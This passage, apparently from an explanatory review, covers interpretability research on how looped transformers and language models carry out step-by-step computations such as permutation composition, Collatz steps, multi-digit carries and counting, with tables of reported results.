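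They instead record when each answer becomes final. For an input of length n that the model solves, the convergence time τ(n, i) is the first pass after which the decoded output at position i does not change. If the output at one position over six passes is B, A, C, C, C, C, its convergence time is 3. The whole input's convergence time is that of its slowest position, and how this grows with n indicates the kind of algorithm. The following numbers are invented to show the patterns.

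| Inputs n | Shortcut of fixed depth | Associative scan | Loop, one input per pass | Loop, two inputs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 32 | 3 | 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 64 | 3 | 6 | 64 | 32 |

To check the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a parity model in which each bit became visible one pass after the previous one, which forced the model to work sequentially. Its convergence time grew by exactly one pass per bit. The check is less convincing for models that take shortcuts. In parity models with a fixed budget of 12 passes, convergence time grew by about 0.4 passes per bit over the short range of lengths they could solve, though it might have been expected to stay constant.

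Convergence time also works only if a correct answer stays correct on later passes. In Zhou and colleagues' basic models, early answers appeared on schedule but were then lost, so almost no input had all 32 answers correct at the same pass. Convergence time would miss the loop in such a model, so researchers have to record when each answer is first correct.

### Speed depends on the training budget

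In Zhang and colleagues' main task, models had to compose permutations and give the correct product at every position. Every model that learned the task for the permutation groups S4 or A5 solved the positions from left to right, and each pass extended the solved part by a roughly constant number of positions. Zhang and colleagues call the edge of the solved part the frontier and its speed v. None of these models used a scan or the fixed-depth shortcut that exists for S4.

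The speed closely followed the number of passes available in training, as these results for S4 show.

| Passes for n inputs in training | Inputs per pass needed to finish | Median speed v |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

With n_tr for the training length and T_tr for the number of training passes, the rule is

v ≈ n_tr / T_tr

A pass therefore performs one step only if training provides one pass per input. With twice as many passes, the model uses two per step, and with a quarter as many, it processes four inputs per pass. The models had to work at least this fast to finish in time, so the more surprising result is that they worked no faster. Zhang and colleagues did not search for faster solutions that would be just as easy to learn, so they leave open whether training really favors slower ones.

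The rule has limits. On parity, the speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5 bits per pass, however many passes the model had, perhaps because combining two bits is so easy that slowing down has no benefit. On A5, models that needed a speed of 4 reached only about 2.5.

The researchers also changed a finished model's speed by retraining it with a different budget. An A5 model that handled one input per pass sped up to two under a tighter budget, and S4 models slowed from 2.4 inputs per pass to 1.2 under a looser one. This worked in every run they tried, whereas only 8 of 22 A5 models learned the task from scratch with one pass per input. Finding the loop therefore seems harder than changing its speed.

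S5 was harder to learn than A5 because its multiplication table is larger, with 14,400 entries compared with 3,600. When the researchers extended the initial training on pairs of permutations, all ten runs learned S5. The complexity barrier for permutations of five objects doesn't explain the difficulty, because it concerns networks of fixed depth and these models got more passes for longer inputs.

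### A worked example

The frontier's speed also suggests when to stop. If a model solves v positions per pass, it should finish n inputs after

T* = ⌈n / v⌉

passes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Zhang and colleagues trained some S4 models with a budget that grew only with the logarithm of the length, about ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3 passes. For 32 inputs that is 8 passes. The median speed of these models was 2, so after 8 passes the frontier should be at position 16, and the model should need 32/2 = 16 passes to finish. The table compares this prediction with the average accuracy over all positions in three of the models.

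| Passes | Positions solved at v = 2 | Predicted share solved | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 25% | 38% |
| 8 | 16 | 50% | 69% |
| 12 | 24 | 75% | 95% |
| 16 | 32 | 100% | 97% |
| 24 | 32 | 100% | 91% |
| 32 | 32 | 100% | 85% |
| 48 | 32 | 100% | 78% |

Accuracy was highest at the predicted 16 passes, twice the training budget. With fewer passes, it was higher than predicted, partly because some models were faster than the median, with speeds of up to 2.4. After 16 passes, accuracy fell, a problem known as overthinking.

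The rule cannot help if the steps become unreliable. For 64 inputs, it gives 32 passes. The same models were only 60% accurate with that many passes, and their best accuracy at any tested number of passes was 66%.

### Does the frontier carry the computation?

Convergence times come from decoded outputs, so Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the states. They replaced the vector at one position after one pass with the vector from another input and let the remaining passes run. This caused errors only at later positions that the frontier had not yet reached. If the frontier moves two positions per pass, for example, the first 10 positions are safe after pass 5 from errors introduced earlier in the sequence. The boundary between safe and vulnerable positions moved at the speed the researchers had measured from the outputs. They call this pattern of damage a cone.

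The patches also revealed a difference between the models that did not show up in accuracy or speed. When the researchers overwrote an answer that an S4 model had already computed, the position almost always stayed wrong. An A5 model corrected nearly all such answers, which means it could recompute a result as well as store it. Both models advance step by step, but a researcher who patched only finished positions might conclude that the A5 model does not use its states.

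The frontier also helped predict which models would be accurate on longer inputs. For each of three tasks, Zhang and colleagues took 16 runs of the same recipe, measured them on at most 32 inputs, and compared the results with accuracy on 64 and 128 inputs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the measurement ranked the runs in exactly the same order as their accuracy.

| Measurement on at most 32 inputs | S4 | A5 | Parity |
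|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions the frontier finished within the training budget | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of states in successive passes | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |

Similarity was informative only for A5, where it distinguished models that were still computing from those that had never learned to combine more than a few permutations. It had little predictive value among models that all run a loop.

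On a public benchmark for running parities, two of four models trained on 32-bit strings with one pass per bit got at least 96% of 128-bit strings completely right. The other two failed at 64 bits, and none of the four solved any 256-bit string. A frontier therefore makes success on longer inputs more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Does sharing weights produce the loop?

Li and colleagues found that untied transformers trained to compose permutations used scans, whereas Zhang and colleagues' looped models worked from left to right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing weights causes models to learn the loop. Their main control experiment kept the effective depth at 12 and varied how many different sets of weights the layers used. The table shows accuracy on 64 inputs.

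| Group and model size | 1 set (fully shared) | 2 sets | 3 sets | 12 sets (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, same width | 21% | 27% | 30% | 26% |
| S4, same number of parameters | 21% | 28% | 27% | 15% |
| A5, same width | 10% | 23% | 17% | 15% |
| A5, same number of parameters | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

Untied models were slightly more accurate than fully shared ones of the same width, and did worse only when the researchers narrowed their layers to keep the number of parameters equal. Sharing weights therefore uses parameters efficiently, but these results don't show that it is essential. They also measure accuracy rather than convergence time, so the claim that sharing weights changes the algorithm rests mainly on a comparison with other researchers' untied models, which were trained under different conditions.

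Looped models can also vary in step size. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* trained twelve models that differed only in their random seed to follow eight arrows in eight passes. Judging by the most common output after each pass, five models advanced one node per pass. Two advanced two nodes per pass, reached the answer early and stayed there. The other five were irregular. Zhang and colleagues' rule would predict one node per pass for all twelve. Training may explain this mismatch, since these models always had eight passes, even for walks of one or two arrows, and got feedback only on the final node.

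The researchers also showed that the state entering the block can determine the size of the step. They froze a model that had six passes to follow eight arrows and trained a small linear map to adjust its state before a seventh pass. With one version of the map, the model moved one node beyond the answer in 99.6% of cases, and with another it moved two nodes in 98.2%. Because the map adjusts each token separately, it cannot read the graph, so the frozen block has to find the next node. Copying only the second layer's attention patterns from a two-node run into a one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, averaged over three models.

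The same weights can therefore follow one arrow or two, depending on their input. One could still describe this as a single update rule, but the state would then have to include a signal for the step size as well as the current node. The control weakened with repetition, and after three consecutive uses of the one-node map, only 56.3% of the answers were right.

### Chaining facts stored in the weights

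In all the tasks so far, the prompt contains everything the model needs. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether looping also helps when the facts are stored in the weights, as with "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". An untied model may have stored the fact about the performer's spouse in early layers, which have already run by the time later layers identify the performer. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can look up any fact on any pass.

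The researchers trained small models on invented facts, some of which were never combined with others during training. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers could not combine these facts at all. A four-layer block that ran at least twice learned to do so after very long training. In the looped model, the logit lens showed the intermediate entity first and the answer later. The intermediate entity also appeared in the eight-layer model, but the second lookup failed.

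A looped model trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts solved chains of up to 19 facts when it ran for more than eight passes. Adding passes at test time helped only models trained with more than four.

Kohli and colleagues set certain output matrices to zero at the start of training, so that each block initially left its input unchanged. When they used ordinary random starting weights instead, their results varied widely from run to run. Sesodia and colleagues initialized their looped models the same way, but not their untied ones, which may explain part of the difference in how easily the two learned.

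### Extra passes and when to stop

Zhou and colleagues' basic models gave the right final state every time at pass 32, the number of passes used in training, but only 61% of the time at pass 33 and 22% at pass 64. If each pass had performed one step and the models had then held their answer, the extra passes would have done no harm. These models got feedback only on the last position at the last pass, so nothing in training required them to keep an answer once they had reached it.

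A small change in training fixed this. The researchers graded one randomly chosen position instead of always the last, so answers to early positions had to remain readable for many passes after the model computed them. The final state was still right 99.8% of the time at pass 64. Varying the number of training passes also helped. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) found the same for binary addition. Models trained with a fixed number of passes were often accurate only within a narrow range around that number, while models trained with up to five passes more or fewer were less sensitive to the number of passes. Their results on long inputs also varied less between runs. A wider range of up to ten passes made results on long inputs somewhat worse, so training that makes answers more stable does not always make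 them more accurate.

Whether a model can settle on a useful answer also depends on its design. Labovich (2026) proved in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that looped networks that receive the input only at the start cannot have fixed points that depend strongly on it. Adding the input again on every pass, with suitable normalisation, avoids this problem. However, Kohli and colleagues report that adding the input again did not stop overthinking in their models.

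Zhang and colleagues' stopping rule requires the length of the problem and the model's speed. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, need neither, because their model stops when its state hardly changes any more. They compare the largest change in any number of the state with the largest number in the new state:

r = max |z_new − z_old| / max |z_new|

and stop once r falls below a threshold, such as 0.1. After training on 32 permutations, their models were about 98% accurate on 128, for both A5 and S5, and the number of passes grew smoothly with the length. That growth is what one would expect from a loop, but it says little about what happens in each pass.

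A steady output does not reliably show that the computation is finished. Kohli and colleagues found that stopping when the output probabilities barely changed often cut the computation short, because the probabilities can hold steady for a while when they are still spread over many answers. They got better results by also requiring low entropy, meaning that most of the probability is on a few answers.

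Stopping each position separately also risks stopping it too early. Zhou and colleagues froze the vector at each position at the pass where its answer first became correct. In the models that kept their answers best, this reduced accuracy on the final state from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each position two passes later restored it to 99.8%. The answer can be read from the vector before the vector is ready for later positions to use, so researchers who rely on a probe or logit lens can date a step slightly too early.

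### How far the small models carry

The studies found that looped transformers can learn to work through a problem in order, and the interventions show that later steps depend on earlier states. The architecture does not fix the number of steps per pass. Sesodia and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that this number adapts to the number of passes in training. The findings differ mainly in how regular the learned process is. Zhang and colleagues' successful runs look alike, while the walks on graphs vary from one run to the next.

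Training probably explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues required a correct answer at every position, so each intermediate product was a training target. Sesodia and colleagues gave no feedback on intermediate nodes within a walk, but they also trained on every shorter walk, and the third node of an eight-hop walk is the answer to a three-hop question. Ordinary text rarely supplies such a complete set of easier questions. The models in both studies also had at most about 26 million parameters, and every problem had one correct state at each step. The results show what training can produce under these conditions, but large looped language models need to be tested separately.

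Even on a synthetic task, a looped model may answer correctly without performing every step. In an early version of their experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 40 facts, and the models appeared to solve chains of 80. Activation patching on a 60-fact chain showed that the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations. In that dataset, many starting points led to the same entity, so the end of the chain was often enough to guess the answer. The researchers rebuilt the data so that each relation was a permutation of the entities, which ensures that following the same relations from different starting points leads to different entities.

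## What do a model's mistakes reveal about its loops?

Kohli and colleagues' model gave right answers, so they needed activation patching to discover that it was guessing. Wrong answers can be easier to interpret. Suppose a program should double its input five times, so that 3 gives 96. If it returns 48, it probably doubled only four times, and if it returns 729, it probably tripled the input five times, but an answer of 71 would fit neither explanation.

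A single wrong answer could be a coincidence, so researchers compare many of them. Each fault also predicts which inputs should go wrong.

| Fault | Example | Where errors should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong update rule | 729 | On nearly all inputs, even those that need only one step |
| Wrong number of repetitions | 48 | On inputs whose number of steps the model misjudges |
| No algorithm | 71 | On inputs unlike the training data, whatever their number of steps |

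### Two loops of unknown length

Charton and Narayanan (2025) analysed errors this way in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, using Collatz sequences. In such a sequence, the number after n is n/2 if n is even and (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd.

A long Collatz step combines several of these steps. Starting from an odd number, it applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. The lengths of these two loops, k and k', depend on the starting number. From 19, the first loop gives 29 and then 44, and the second gives 22 and then 11, so both lengths are 2 and the model should answer 11.

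The result also follows from a formula, because each pass through the first loop multiplies n + 1 by 3/2:

((3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k'

For 19, this gives (45 − 1) / 4 = 11. The formula requires k and k', which depend on the number's last binary digits. Here k is the number of 1s at the end, so 19, or 10011 in binary, has k = 2. A more complicated pattern in the digits before those 1s determines k'.

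Charton and Narayanan trained transformers on odd numbers up to a trillion, written in each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Many models' accuracy ended up close to one of a few levels, which match the share of odd numbers with particular loop lengths.

| Example | Accuracy | Loop lengths (k, k') learned | Share of odd numbers with these lengths |
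|---|---|---|---|
| Base 3 | 25% | (1, 1) | 25% |
| Base 11 | 37% | also (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| Base 5 | 55% | also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.25% |
| Base 27 | 71% | also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.875% |

The models were almost perfect on the loop lengths they had learned and less than 1% accurate on all others. During training, accuracy jumped whenever a model mastered a new class of inputs. In every base, the models learned the classes in the same order, from short loops to long ones.

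### Right calculation, wrong length

The wrong answers also followed a pattern. For example, 53 has k = 1 and k' = 4, since it leads to 80, which is then halved four times to 40, 20, 10 and 5. For k = 1, the base-27 model had learned second loops of up to three halvings. If it stops after three, it should answer 10, twice the correct answer of 5.

In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two. Right answers are always odd, yet a quarter of the base-27 model's answers were even. In even bases, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the models almost always gave odd answers. Their wrong answers were often close to, but not exactly, the right answer multiplied by a power of two.

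If the first loop was longer than any a model had learned, the model usually answered as if that loop had the longest length it had learned and the second loop had length 1. Charton and Narayanan found that in over 90% of all failures, the models applied the correct calculation with the wrong loop lengths. A wrong update rule would also have produced wrong answers for the shortest loops, and there would be no reason to expect a model with no algorithm to miss by powers of two.

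The best models made a different kind of mistake. In base 24, 84% of the 243 wrong answers were within 1% of the right one. They typically had the correct first and last digits but some wrong middle digits. Miscounting the passes by one would change the answer by a factor of about 2 or 3/2, so these mistakes look more like arithmetic errors than miscounts.

All of this behavioural evidence shows which function the answers follow, but the models may not have repeated any step, because the formula gives the result without computing the intermediate numbers. Charton and Narayanan describe the models as learning a separate function for each pair of loop lengths. A model that had learned a general loop with a test for when to stop would presumably not need to learn each length separately.

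It is also unclear how the models in odd bases recognised binary endings. When the researchers trained models to convert numbers between bases, nearly all failed unless one base was a multiple of the other. Models trained to output only k and k' were perfect in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but in odd bases they always output 1 for both. Models might learn long loops last because these are rare in the data, but when the researchers made all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common in training, accuracy in odd bases fell to almost zero.

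Researchers could look inside the model for 29, 44 and 22 in successive layers when the input is 19. They could also look for a stored value of k' and change it. If the model uses that value, raising it by one should halve the answer, apart from rounding.

Finding k' with a probe would not be enough. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained models on single Collatz steps and compared probes on a trained encoder (the part of the model that reads the number), an untrained encoder and the raw digits. The table gives the probes' accuracy in base 8.

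| Source of the probe's input | Remainder of n after division by 16 | First digit of the next number |
|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 85.2% |
| Trained encoder | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so a probe can read it even if the model has learned nothing. Collatz loop lengths depend on the same kind of remainder, and a probe for them would need the same two baselines.

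### A carry that travels left

Long addition is also a loop, much like the one for adding 1 to a binary number. Each step adds the carry to the next two digits and passes on a 1 if the total is at least 10. Language models usually write the leftmost digit first, so a digit can depend on carries from columns they have not yet written.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* examines how small models add and subtract. The hard cases are cascades, in which a carry passes through consecutive columns that each add up to 9. In 555555555 + 444444448, the 5 and 8 at the right end produce a carry that changes every digit to the left. The longest cascades occur in about three of every 10,000 random ten-digit questions, so a model that failed on all of them could still score 99.97%.

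An earlier study, *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer model handled the digits in parallel and had a high error in one rare scenario. When the later study repeated that experiment, the one-layer model answered 12,621 out of a million five-digit questions wrongly. Adding more cascades to the training data made the model learn faster but did not lower its error, which suggests that the errors were not due to a shortage of examples. With a second layer, the model answered all the questions correctly.

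The researchers then trained 46 models, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. They made 60% of the training questions hard, for instance by changing digits so that columns added up to 9. Twenty-nine of the models exceeded 99.99% accuracy, on numbers of up to 13 digits. Subtraction was harder to learn. A ten-digit addition model made no errors in a million questions, while a ten-digit subtraction model made 6,672.

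The reference algorithm came from inspecting the accurate models. It first labels each column on its own as 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, 0 if 8 or less, and U (uncertain) if 9. A U then takes the carry from the column to its right. Here is the calculation for 472 + 129.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the digits | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Class | 0 | U | 1 |
| Carry passed to the left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
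| Digit written | 5 + 1 = 6 | 9 + 1 = 10, write 0 | 1 |

Once the carries for the uncertain columns are known, the algorithm can output the digits in any order, including left to right. The researchers ran it as an ordinary program on a million additions without an error.

Each of the 29 accurate models had components for all the required parts, though different heads did the same job in different models. The detailed causal tests covered four of these models: six- and eight-digit models for addition alone and for both operations. Earlier work had not shown that such models compute a carry across several columns. In the new tests, patching in the opposite value of the carry that decides a digit changed only that digit, while patching in an equivalent value changed nothing. When the researchers moved the carry signal gradually from 0 to 1, the output switched abruptly from one digit to the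 next. The same happened in addition models for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits.

Several heads supplied the same carry, so no single component was necessary. Because of this redundancy, the researchers missed some heads when they first mapped a model that does six-digit addition and subtraction by ablating one component at a time. When they kept only the components on the map, the model could still add, but its accuracy fell to about 50% on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. Restoring roughly ten of the missed heads raised both figures to at least 94%.

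There is strong evidence that these models compute a carry across several columns and use it. It is less clear whether they loop, because the tests did not identify a head that selects the column whose carry decides the digit. In the researchers' account of a five-digit model, one attention head resolves several uncertain columns at once, which is closer to a parallel shortcut than to a loop that makes one update per column.

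### When one error has two explanations

Some error patterns could come from more than one fault. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Their best model, which had a space between the digits, got 89% of the products right, while a model without spaces got 1%. The remaining errors were mostly in the middle digits, which depend on the most inputs and the largest carries, and almost all were off by one.

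A carry that is one too high or too low would produce a digit neighbouring the correct one. But the model also arranges the digits 0 to 9 in a circle in its token vectors, and a small error in the position on that circle would have the same effect. Researchers cannot tell from the error pattern which of the two happened.

The researchers therefore patched the position that predicts one of the middle digits. They paired products whose column had the same sum before the carry but a different incoming carry, and copied the state before the last layer from one product to the other. The digit shifted by exactly the difference between the carries in 95–100% of cases. For three neighbouring columns, the shift was only partial.

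The model thus holds a usable carry, or perhaps the column's total with the carry already added. The test could not distinguish between these two. It also doesn't show which explanation accounts for the remaining errors. To find out, researchers would have to examine the stored carry on questions the model gets wrong.

Large language models also make mistakes that resemble failed carries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They looked for two kinds of error. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries when a column's total is 9 or fails to carry when it is 10. Together, these accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

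Misalignment has more to do with reading the input than with the update rule. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

Close carry errors behaved roughly like independent accidents. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, it gets through n of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 15, the formula gives 74%. The number of close carries before the first error was often near what the formula predicts, though several models did better than predicted at the last close carry. This pattern fits a procedure with an unreliable step. However, a model that only estimates each column's total would also fail mostly at totals of 9 and 10, where a small error changes the carry.

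### Choosing inputs that separate the explanations

Average accuracy gives most weight to common inputs, on which a heuristic and an exact algorithm often agree. Researchers can learn more from inputs on which the two should give different answers. Liu and colleagues tested parity models on such inputs, using strings with unusual numbers of 1s. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) applied the idea to models that were over 97% accurate at adding two, three or four numbers below 1,000. The models remained generally accurate on new questions in which every column produced the largest possible carry, but they were less accurate the more numbers they had to add.

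Researchers can also predict where a model will struggle. To compute 3n + 1 in base 6, a model can work out the carry leaving each digit from that digit alone, but in base 8 it sometimes also needs the carry coming in. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases like 6 would be easier. In base 6, 500 training numbers were enough for over 90% accuracy on single Collatz steps, while base 8 took more than 4,000. For 5n + 1, bases 10 and 20 were the easy ones, as the same reasoning predicts. These results are good evidence that dependence between digits causes the difficulty, but they don't show how the model handles the carries.

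Errors on longer inputs are harder to interpret. Parallel shortcuts often fail on these inputs, but a model with a sound update rule can also fail if it cannot find the right digits. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, 2025) attributes the language model Mistral-7B's failures on long additions to attention heads that do not take in the whole sequence. An intervention during the model's computation raised accuracy on 20-digit additions from 2% to 38%. The model evidently had part of the ability already, so its low accuracy did not mean it had no method.

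How accuracy declines can help identify the cause. A model that counts by adding 1 for each item, and occasionally slips, should make small errors that grow with the list's length. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan found that more than 100 model variants instead counted repeated letters exactly up to some limit and then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. They conclude that the models have a limited supply of internal states for counting.

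Researchers studied counting errors in Gemma 3 27B, which first miscounted at 27 items. Up to that point, activations along one direction in its residual stream tracked the count almost perfectly, but then the relationship broke down. Replacing the states of all the items with those from a list of another length changed the answer, most strongly around layer 31 of 62. The errors therefore seem to come from the state that holds the count rather than the rule for updating it. Resetting the activations along that direction did not reliably correct the errors, so the model must hold part of the count elsewhere.

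## Do large language models loop internally?

Gemma 3 27B kept its count while reading through a list, which gave it a position for each item. A model can also work through steps across its layers, before it produces the next token. Small looped transformers can learn to do this on synthetic tasks. Researchers have looked for such steps in language models trained on ordinary text, both the few with a looped block and those whose layers have separate weights.

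### Huginn's missing intermediate results

Huginn-3.5B is a looped language model with eight layers and 3.5 billion parameters. The first two layers run once, the next four form a block that can run any number of times, and the last two, called the coda, turn the result into a prediction. The block receives the output of the first two layers on every pass. Huginn's developers varied the number of passes during training and scored only the final prediction.

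In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Huginn on 2,000 short calculations such as (9 + 8) × 2. They told the model to give only the answer and ran the block 16 times. It got 19% right. For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn worked step by step, 6 should climb towards the top of its ranking of possible tokens in the early passes, and 7 should follow later.

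The researchers kept the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. Both numbers rose quickly in rank in the first few passes. The answer generally ranked above the intermediate result, although the two swapped places at around pass 6 in most examples. The swap might mean that the model revises its answer in light of the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues left the question open.

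More passes also helped little on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it reached 24.9% under the same strict marking. The passes are therefore a poor substitute for written steps, though they may still perform some steps.

The researchers used two readouts, the logit lens and the coda lens, which often disagreed. The coda lens sends a state through the coda before scoring tokens. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens was the one that gave digits. The researchers therefore read each lens only at the layer where it worked best. They acknowledge that Huginn may hold its steps in a form that neither lens reveals, and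 suggest activation patching as a better test.

### Is the readout to blame?

Later work on other looped models makes this objection more plausible. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter model on chains of invented facts. The answer first ranked top at pass 1 for chains of one fact and at pass 4 for chains of ten, so longer chains did take more computation. Yet the intermediate entities never appeared at the output layer. By contrast, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a looped model that learned from written-out reasoning steps, and those steps can be read directly from its final state. Whether a model keeps its intermediate results in readable form seems to depend on its training, and nothing in Huginn's training required it.

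Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tried a more sensitive readout. In Huginn, the Jacobian lens works over a distance of only about two passes, so they fitted separate lenses for targets throughout the computation. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", they could read "Tokyo" from pass 2 or 3 through the last of the 16 passes. When asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn answered with the euro, and Italy hardly appeared at any depth. The better lens didn't uncover a hidden chain there, but Huginn may not have formed one, since it got the question wrong.

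Their interventions are more informative. The block receives information from the prompt on every pass. Partway through the computation, they replaced this with information from a prompt that differed by one word. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap began at pass 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one reached or approached the top of the ranking within about four. They also cut the incoming prompt information to a quarter of its strength or less. Doing this for only the last four passes changed the next token on all eight prompts.

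Huginn therefore keeps recomputing its answer from the prompt instead of building it up over 16 passes. On these prompts, any chain of steps must fit into about four passes. This limit is better evidence against a long loop than the missing intermediate results, because it does not depend on researchers being able to read the states. It does not show what Huginn does on harder problems, and Huginn's low accuracy on those gives researchers few correct computations to study.

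### A looped model that researchers can read

Ouro-2.6B, the other main looped language model, avoids much of the readout problem. It runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. During training, its developers scored its prediction after every pass, so the model learned to produce states that the logit lens can read at those points. Wang and Reid found that the top prediction after pass 3 matched the final one for 92% of tokens. In three examples, when the answer settled depended on how hard the question was.

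| Question | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Passes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Currency of the country shaped like a boot | "boots", "footwear" | Italy | Italy |
| 47 + 38 | No settled answer | "eighty" at the end of the pass | The answer settles in pass 4 |

To solve the riddle, the model has to identify Italy before it can name the currency, but this intermediate step doesn't necessarily require a second pass. A single pass through 48 layers leaves room for many operations. The Eiffel Tower question also requires identifying a country first, and Ouro apparently found and used it within one pass.

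Wang and Reid then changed the intermediate concept, as in changing Italy to another country, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they held the new concept in place during passes 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21% when they held it during pass 2 alone. In the pass-2-only trials that failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 after pass 2 and then fell to 44, while the original answer returned to first place.

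The later passes had evidently recomputed the original concept. Each pass in Ouro receives only the previous pass's output state, so the patched state must still have held enough other information about the prompt to restore the concept. Zhang and colleagues' small A5 models repaired overwritten results in a similar way, although those models did advance step by step. Because a patch in Ouro may replace too little of the state, a failed patch is weak evidence that the intermediate concept is unimportant.

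### The same stages in every pass

Studying single concepts reveals little about how a pass is organised. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared whole passes in four looped models: Huginn, Parcae, a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, and a version of Llama with a loop added after its original training. They ran each model for 128 passes on 256 word problems and measured how far each layer's output vectors were from their values on the last pass.

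In every model except Ouro, the vectors quickly settled. Each layer in the block settled on a fixed point of its own, so the residual stream kept changing within a pass but not from one pass to the next. With a block of two layers, B_1 and B_2, this would mean

B_1(a) = b

B_2(b) = a

The state alternates between a and b, and each complete pass returns it to a. Blayney and colleagues proved that when the vectors settle, the attention patterns must settle too, and they observed this in the models. Ouro's vectors kept drifting, but its attention patterns stayed similar between passes for the first eight passes.

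They also compared the passes with the stages described in earlier work on ordinary language models. Early layers tend to combine information from different tokens, middle layers build representations useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. The researchers tracked the first stage by measuring how evenly attention was spread over the text. A single pass through Ouro resembled the whole depth of an ordinary Llama model, and a pass through Parcae resembled a version trained with only one pass. The modified Llama repeated its original middle stages. Huginn's passes also repeated a pattern, but not one known from ordinary models, perhaps because Huginn rescales its residual stream at every layer.

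In Ouro, the early layers of each later pass move the state away from the format that the output layer reads, and the later layers move it back. So a pass is closer to a full round of ordinary processing than to one elementary operation. That round could still advance a longer computation by one step. If it did, some heads would probably read from a new place on each pass, as an iteration head does with each token it writes. The stable attention patterns are evidence against this, but the researchers averaged over heads and examples, so they could have missed a few heads whose attention shifts between passes.

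Huginn's first passes do contribute something. Probes for the answers to multiple-choice science questions became much more accurate over the first ten or so passes and then levelled off. This gradual improvement fits refining a rough answer at least as well as carrying out a sequence of distinct steps.

### Movement after the answer

Ouro's drift doesn't necessarily mean that it is still reasoning when the other models have finished, because a state can keep changing after the useful computation is over. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found this in much smaller puzzle-solving networks, which have 7 to 27 million parameters and are not language models.

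Park and Rusch tested Movahedi and colleagues' fixed-point model, which stops when its state hardly changes. Near a solution, the state often flips back and forth around the fixed point, and the flipping dies out slowly. Park and Rusch removed the flipping component from the state once, close to the solution, and let the network continue as usual. It settled after 162 steps instead of 218 and gave the same answer.

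They then designed a network whose state can rotate in certain ways without changing its answer, and ignored those rotations when deciding whether it had finished. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, the new network's median stopping point was step 27, compared with step 122 for the fixed-point model. The new network was right 99.9% of the time when it stopped, and the fixed-point model 91.1%. On mazes with a single solution, however, the new network stopped slightly later, at step 42 instead of 36. The two networks were trained separately, so the difference on Sudoku may partly reflect a faster method of solving the puzzle.

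Oscillation can help a model reach the right answer. When the researchers suppressed the flipping before the fixed-point model's answer had stabilised, accuracy fell. Researchers therefore have to test whether a late pass affects the answer, because they can't tell from whether the state is still changing.

### Do ordinary models use more layers for longer problems?

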